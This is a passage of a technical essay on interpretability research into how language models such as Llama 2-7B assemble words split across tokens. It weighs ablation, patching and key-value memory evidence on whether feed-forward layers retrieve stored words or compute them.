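The timing is weaker evidence than it looks. As in the earlier example of "ts" and "cats", the last token's own embedding can hide a word that is already in the hidden state. A layer's update doesn't include that embedding, so we would expect the lens to show the word earlier in the updates than in the hidden state for any component that writes the word, including attention. Applying the lens to attention outputs as well would show whether feed-forward layers differ in this respect.

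### Removing the updates

The ablations test whether the model depends on these updates. In the first, Kaplan and colleagues took single-token words from WikiText that end in "ing", "ion" or "est", and split each before the ending, so that "eating" became "eat" and "ing". An ending like "ing" fits thousands of words, so the last token alone isn't enough to identify the word. They used the logit lens to find the feed-forward updates that decode as the whole word, set those updates to zero, and measured how often they could still find the word in the hidden state with the lens. They zeroed about 5% of the updates, or one or two layers out of 32.

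The second experiment tested behaviour. The model had to predict capital cities from countries, with the names either intact or split.

| Condition | Suffix words found by the logit lens | Capitals predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Names intact | – | 95% |
| Split | 85% | 88% |
| Split, random updates removed | little or no change | 74% |
| Split, word-matching updates removed | 18% | 41% |

The fall from 85% to 18% is large, but the test is partly circular. It uses the lens to pick the updates that point towards "eating", then uses the same lens to check whether the sum of the remaining updates still does, so some loss is almost guaranteed.

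The size of the loss still suggests that, for most of these words, one or two updates supply a large part of what the lens detects, and that the rest of the network doesn't make up for their removal. Suppose the hidden state is 3·e_ing + 4·e_eating, with perpendicular vectors of equal length. If the removed updates had supplied only 0.5 of the 4, the coefficient for "eating" would still be larger, at 3.5 to 3. If they had supplied 2, it would fall to 2, and the lens would detect "ing" instead.

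The capital-city task avoids the circularity because its score depends on the model's answer. Removing random updates lowered the score by 14 points, twice as much as splitting the names did, so removing updates does general harm. Targeted removal lowered it by 47 points, from 88% to 41%. The 33-point difference between random and targeted removal is a fairer estimate of the specific effect, and is still large for one or two updates.

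How far to trust the 33 points depends on the random control. Kaplan and colleagues say only that they removed the same proportion of random feed-forward layers, and don't mention matching them for depth. Depth matters because when Busigin and Pinter removed one feed-forward output at a time in Llama 2-7B, the damage to split words was concentrated in the earliest layers and negligible beyond layer 3. Two layers drawn at random from 32 would miss layers 0 to 3 about three times out of four. If the targeted updates tend to come earlier than the random ones, some of the 33 points may come from interfering with earlier layers.

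A better control would replace each targeted update with the update that the same layer produces for an unrelated word. This would keep the update's depth and roughly its usual size, and change only what is specific to the word. Busigin and Pinter used this kind of control in their copying experiments, where vectors from unrelated words had almost no effect on how well the model's top prediction matched its top prediction for the intact word.

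The capital-city task also doesn't distinguish recognising a country from recalling facts about it. As Kaplan and colleagues note, earlier research found that feed-forward layers add associated information to the names of entities. An update that decodes as "France" might also carry information that leads to "Paris", in which case removing it would lower accuracy even if the model had already recognised the country. The researchers could check this by removing updates from the same layers when the name is intact. If accuracy fell as much, the updates would have more to do with recalling facts than with assembling names.

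Even so, two different scores agree, and better controls are unlikely to remove the whole effect, so the model very probably needs these updates. But removing an update has the same result whether the layer retrieved it from storage or computed it on the spot. The suffix words are especially weak evidence of retrieval, since a general rule for adding "ing" to a verb could produce "eating" without a stored entry for that word.

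## Do the feed-forward layers look up a stored word or compute one?

If the feed-forward layers retrieve stored words, the model should do best on words that were common in its training data, even ones like "poor" whose pieces give no clue to the meaning. It should have little stored for combinations that never appeared there. If the layers compute words by a general procedure, as Busigin and Pinter argue, the model should handle an invented verb ending in "ing" about as well as a rare real one. A model could also do both, storing irregular words and computing regular ones.

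### Splits that work and splits that fail

Busigin and Pinter worked with 8,933 English words that Llama 2-7B's tokenizer keeps whole. They split these words in two and measured how closely the model's late hidden state for the split word resembled its state for the intact one. They call the measure canonicity:

canonicity = cos(state at the split word's last token, state at the intact word), both at layer 30 of 32

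A value of 1 means the two states point in the same direction. The researchers stopped before the final layer because that layer reshapes the state to predict the next token.

The model's predictions can depend heavily on how a word is split. After "ad" + "vanced" it makes nearly the same predictions as after "advanced", including "technology". After "advance" + "d", the split that follows the word's grammar, it predicts "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" had begun a new word, "draft" or "diet". Across all splits, the fifth with the highest canonicity led to the same top prediction as the intact word 78% of the time, compared with 24% for the lowest fifth. Canonicity therefore tracks the model's behaviour well, although a split word could in principle score badly and still produce the right predictions through a different representation.

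The researchers then paired successful splits with failed ones that share a token. "Po" + "or" has a canonicity of 0.91 and "err" + "or" only 0.48. These share their last token, so the difference must come from what attention brings over from the first. Other pairs share their first token, such as "fo" + "lder" (0.94) and "fo" + "od" (0.51), so the difference must start with the last token.

### What each component passes on

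Suppose the model is processing "err" + "or". The researchers replace the output of layer 1's attention at "or" with the output from the "po" + "or" run, let the remaining layers work normally, and check how far the result at layer 30 resembles "poor". They report the share of the gap that this closes:

gap closed = (patched − failed) / (successful − failed)

Across 6,409 pairs with the same last token, copying this one vector raised the average similarity from 0.44 to 0.69. The successful splits reached 0.91, so the copy closed 53% of the gap. Copying any other single component closed less of it.

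Attention also moves information between ordinary words, so Busigin and Pinter tried the same copy on pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat". A two-word phrase has no intact version to compare with, so they measured similarity to the successful run's late state instead. By this measure, the copy closed 6.2% of the gap for ordinary words and 50.8% for split words. The comparison is slightly uneven because they chose the split pairs for a large difference in outcome and mention no such selection for the phrases, but that seems unlikely to explain an eightfold difference.

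The result reverses when the pair shares its first token. Copying layer 1's attention output from "fo" + "lder" into "fo" + "od" closes only 1% of the gap, while copying the feed-forward output closes 53%. The attention outputs in such pairs were already almost identical, with an average cosine of 0.95.

The ablations left open whether attention alone might deliver the finished word. This shows that it can't in layer 1, since it sends nearly the same vector for "folder" as for "food", one specific to "fo". Three attention heads carry most of this signal, and copying their outputs alone closed 39% of the gap in the pairs with a shared last token. The vectors they write point only slightly towards the intact word's embedding, with a mean cosine of 0.053. Random directions in 4,096 dimensions would typically give a cosine about 0.016 above or below zero, so the alignment is very weak but greater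 than chance.

The feed-forward result is harder to interpret. The copied output might represent "folder", or it might mainly represent "lder", which later layers then combine with the "fo" that attention has already delivered. Copying the output from another word with the same ending, such as "ho" + "lder", would help distinguish these possibilities. If that also pushed "fo" + "od" towards "folder", the output would carry little information beyond the word's last token.

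Both copies also changed what the model predicted next. The table shows how often its top prediction matched its prediction for the intact word from the successful run.

| Copied from layer 1 | Failed split | With a vector from an unrelated word | With the vector from the successful split | Successful split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention output (same last token) | 3.5% | 3.9% | 27.6% | 60.4% |
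| Feed-forward output (same first token) | 1.9% | 2.9% | 26.8% | 64.0% |

These results support the division of labour that Kaplan and colleagues proposed, and they are much better evidence for the attention step than attention weights could be. They don't favour computation over retrieval, because a layer that looked up "folder" after receiving "fo" and "lder" would also produce an output worth copying.

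### Longer words and other models

Words split into more tokens take more layers to assemble, but not many more. Busigin and Pinter copied the whole hidden state at the last token, one layer at a time. The copy first closed 80% of the gap at layer 2 for two-token words, layer 5 for three-token words and layer 6 for six-token words.

The middle tokens help pass information along. In "ant" + "ic" + "ipa" + "tion", attention can carry information about "ant" to "ic" and "ipa" first, and from there to "tion". To test this, the researchers replaced the states at the middle tokens with states from a failed split that had the same middle tokens but a different first one. Each middle token mattered for only two or three layers, starting about one layer later than the token before it. Replacing all of them at once lowered canonicity by up to 9% in three-token words and 21% in five-token words. In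 the longer words, this drop exceeded the sum of the separate losses, so the middle tokens are partly redundant. Mehta and colleagues also found that prefixes such as "Lay" become readable before "Layla", which we would expect if the middle tokens take part in the assembly.

The same two stages appeared in all twelve models that Busigin and Pinter examined, always with attention first, but at different depths. The depth varied with how the models represent word order. Six of them, including Llama 2, use rotary encoding, which makes attention depend directly on how far apart two tokens are. These reached the 80% mark for two-token words between layers 1 and 3. Five older models add a learned vector for each absolute position and reached it between layers 5 and 10. BLOOM, which uses a third scheme, reached it at layer 5 but needed 17 layers for four-token words.

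The proposed explanation, which is plausible but untested, is that a head with access to distances can pick out the previous token immediately, while the older models must first compute which token that is. The closest to a matched comparison is GPT-J and GPT-Neo, which share a tokenizer and training data. GPT-J reached the mark at layer 1 and GPT-Neo at layer 5, but GPT-J is more than four times as large. Training the same model twice, once with each scheme, would be a proper test.

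### Why patching finds the word so early

In Llama 2-7B, patching indicates that two-token words are mostly assembled by layer 2, while Patchscopes works best at layers 5 to 7 and the logit lens near layer 15. These results are compatible because the methods need different things from a state. When researchers copy a state after layer 2, the next 28 layers still process it before they measure the result, so the state only has to contain enough for those layers to finish assembling the word. The logit lens allows no further processing, so it needs a state that already resembles the word's vocabulary vector. Patchscopes falls in between because it runs the state through the network again, but in an unfamiliar place.

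A result from Busigin and Pinter also supports this explanation. They found a single direction in the hidden state at layer 2 that predicts whether a split will succeed. Given one split from the best fifth and one from the worst fifth, this direction ranks them correctly 94% of the time. So the outcome is largely determined well before the lens can decode the word.

Kaplan and colleagues see the feed-forward layers' role in retrieving words emerge only around layers 3 and 4. The model may identify the word in layer 1, and a later layer could still supply a stored vector for it. The earlier finding that removing any one feed-forward output beyond layer 3 does little harm counts against retrieval in a single late layer. It counts much less against retrieval spread over several layers, because the other layers could make up for the loss.

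### Does a smooth response rule out retrieval?

Busigin and Pinter base their direct argument against retrieval on a further experiment, in which they multiplied layer 1's feed-forward output at the last token by a factor α between 0 and 4. Canonicity rose steadily from 0.78 at α = 0 to 0.95 at the normal strength, α = 1, and then declined. They conclude that the absence of any threshold, plateau or step "rules out a discrete key-value retrieval account".

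It doesn't, because even a perfect dictionary would produce such a curve. Imagine a layer that recognises "poor" and returns exactly one stored vector, (0, 3). The state before the layer is (4, 0), and the state for the intact word is (4, 3). Scaling the dictionary's output gives:

| α | State after the layer | Similarity to the intact word |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (4, 0) | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | (4, 1.5) | 0.96 |
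| 1 | (4, 3) | 1.00 |
| 2 | (4, 6) | 0.94 |
| 4 | (4, 12) | 0.82 |

The curve is smooth although the lookup was all-or-nothing. The scaling happens after the layer has produced its output, so it can't show how the layer produced it. In the key-value formula, α multiplies every coefficient equally, so their proportions don't change. The experiment does show that the later layers respond gradually to the size of this output, which wasn't certain beforehand.

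A better experiment would change the layer's input, but a smooth response there wouldn't rule out storage either. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbian Memories*, wrote down the weights of a feed-forward block that does nothing except store facts, such as the capital of France. They used a formula and no training. For F stored facts, with keys kᵢ and values vᵢ, the block's output for a query q is

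output = (1/F) · (K(k₁, q)·v₁ + K(k₂, q)·v₂ + …)

where K measures how similar the query is to each key. With their construction, K is on average proportional to the square of the dot product.

For example, suppose "po", "err" and "or" have perpendicular vectors of equal length, and each word's key is the sum of its pieces, scaled to length 1. The query for "poor" has a dot product of 1 with its own key and 1/2 with the key for "error", because the two words share "or". The block therefore returns the value for "poor" plus a quarter of the value for "error". If "err" gradually replaces "po" in the query, the output shifts smoothly from one word's value to the other's, even though the block only looks up stored values. Halfway through, both values have a weight of about 0.56.

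Such a memory also works with the imprecise queries that attention produces. Garcia and colleagues show that it returns the right fact as long as the error in the query stays below √(d/(F log F)), where d is the dimension of the vectors and F is the number of facts, so the tolerance shrinks as facts are added. Their theory shows that a smooth function can store facts, but it doesn't yet cover how trained language models store them.

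### From "dictionary" to "soft" lexicon

The word "discrete" in Busigin and Pinter's conclusion matters because key-value memories were never discrete in the research they cite. Geva and colleagues based the idea of key-value memories on an earlier design called a neural memory, which turns the match scores into a probability for each key and returns the average of all the values, weighted by those probabilities. The only difference in a feed-forward layer is that it skips the step that makes the weights add up to 1.

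Kaplan and colleagues did invite the stronger reading, that the feed-forward layers look up a stored word. The main diagram in an earlier version of their paper describes the model as retrieving the word "from an internal dictionary in its feedforward (FFN) layers". In the final version, the diagram refers to an "implicit internal lexicon", and they contrast their soft lexicon with "a key-value dictionary". But the final version still mentions "key-value tables" where it introduces the retrieval step, and "internal dictionaries" in an appendix.

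So the criticism applies to the earlier wording and what remains of it, but the final position already accepts that the output is a graded mixture. The dispute is now over whether the weights hold information about individual words.

### Some words may follow a rule

Peng, Chai and Søgaard (2025) give some evidence in *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models* that the answer depends on the model and the word. They fed six models the two pieces of a word separately, for example "li" and "mit", and added the resulting vectors. They fitted one rotation from these sums to the whole-word vectors, using 2,745 training words. Then they checked on other words whether the rotated sum was nearest to the correct word's vector.

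This worked very well for Aya-expanse and Gemma 2, and moderately well for Falcon and Qwen2.5. Since the rotation was not fitted to the test words, one general rule must account for much of how pieces relate to whole words in these models. In Llama 3 and 3.1, the match was moderate at the embedding layer and then almost disappeared. Peng and colleagues think this suggests "non-linear composition or memorization". In all six models, the rule worked better for words with meaningful parts, such as "prepared" and "hotpot", than for simple words such as "dog".

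This is roughly what we would expect if models compute regular words and store irregular ones. But the study compares vectors without intervening in any feed-forward layer, so it can show only that a simple rule would be good enough, not that the model uses one. It also didn't include Llama 2.

### No one has tested the real multi-token words

A more serious gap is that neither side has tested what the feed-forward layers contribute to words without a token of their own, such as "unhappiness". The logit lens can recognise a word in a feed-forward update only if that word has a vocabulary vector, and researchers can compute canonicity only from the model's state for the intact word, but "unhappiness" has neither. Kaplan and colleagues ran their ablations on split versions of words like "eating" and of country names, and Busigin and Pinter acknowledge that their method can't reach words without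 their own token. The Patchscopes experiments do cover such words, but they read the hidden state without testing the feed-forward layers' part in producing it.

This gap could bias the results against retrieval. "Poor" rarely appeared as "po" + "or" in Llama 2's training data, so training put little pressure on the model to store anything under that combination. If the model stores words by their pieces, it should do so mainly for words like "unhappiness", which appeared as "un" + "h" + "appiness" every time.

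In the closest experiment, from 2023, Google DeepMind's interpretability team studied how a language model gets from an athlete's two-token name to the athlete's sport. They traced this step to five early feed-forward layers, which could identify the sport with 86% accuracy on a filtered set of names. The weights must store the facts, because no rule about names would be enough to work out the sport. Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both played basketball, but that gives no reason to think that a Michael Duncan does.

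Even so, the team found no dictionary-like lookup. They first tested whether individual neurons detect a full name and then supply all the model's information about the person. Across nine facts about Michael Jordan, mostly different neurons mattered for each fact. Blocking the path from one feed-forward layer to the next also lowered performance, so the layers build on one another's results.

The team's second hypothesis was that early layers scramble the two tokens into a distinctive code for each name, and later layers look up that code. The pure form of this hypothesis also failed, because information about the sport built up fairly smoothly across the layers, but the team thought it might be partly true. Recalling a sport isn't the same as forming a representation of the name, but the case shows that a model can depend on stored information and need several layers of computation to retrieve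 it.

### Experiments that could separate the two views

One of Google DeepMind's tests would transfer well to words. If a feed-forward layer f simply added up contributions from the two tokens, then swapping the tokens between two words would leave the total unchanged:

f(err, or) + f(fo, od) = f(err, od) + f(fo, or)

For athletes' names, the outputs of most layers were 60% to 70% of the way to breaking this equality completely. A large violation means that the layer responds to the combination, but it doesn't show that the layer stores the word, because a general rule can also be non-linear. To test for storage, researchers would need to compare real words with invented ones that are just as regular and have equally common pieces. Known names produced larger feed-forward outputs than unknown ones, even in early layers, and a similar difference between real and invented words would favour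 storage.

Researchers could also blend the attention signals from "po" and "err" at the token "or" and watch the feed-forward output. A sudden switch from one word to the other would support a discrete lookup. A gradual change would be consistent with either a lookup or a computation, as the memory built by Garcia and colleagues shows.

Researchers could disable the neurons that matter most for "eating" and see which other words this affects. If it mainly harmed other "ing" words, the neurons would probably implement a rule. If it harmed "eating" and a scattering of unrelated words, storage would be more likely. Checking whether unrelated words share neurons would give results that are harder to interpret, because Gurnee and colleagues found heavy sharing among unrelated phrases, and sharing is also an efficient way to store many items.

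Disabling a whole neuron is imprecise when it serves many words. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) instead split a neuron's weights into directions that each correspond to a small group of vocabulary items, and can remove one direction at a time. When they did this to the vectors that neurons write, the removed direction's items became 87% to 90% less frequent in a Patchscopes readout, while items from the neuron's other directions became slightly more frequent. They ran these tests at layers 4 and 18 of Gemma 2 and layers 18 and 22 of Llama 3.1, so researchers would first have to show that the method works at the depths where these models assemble words. The method also labels directions by vocabulary items, so to measure the effect on "unhappiness", researchers would still have to check whether the model can define or translate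 the word.
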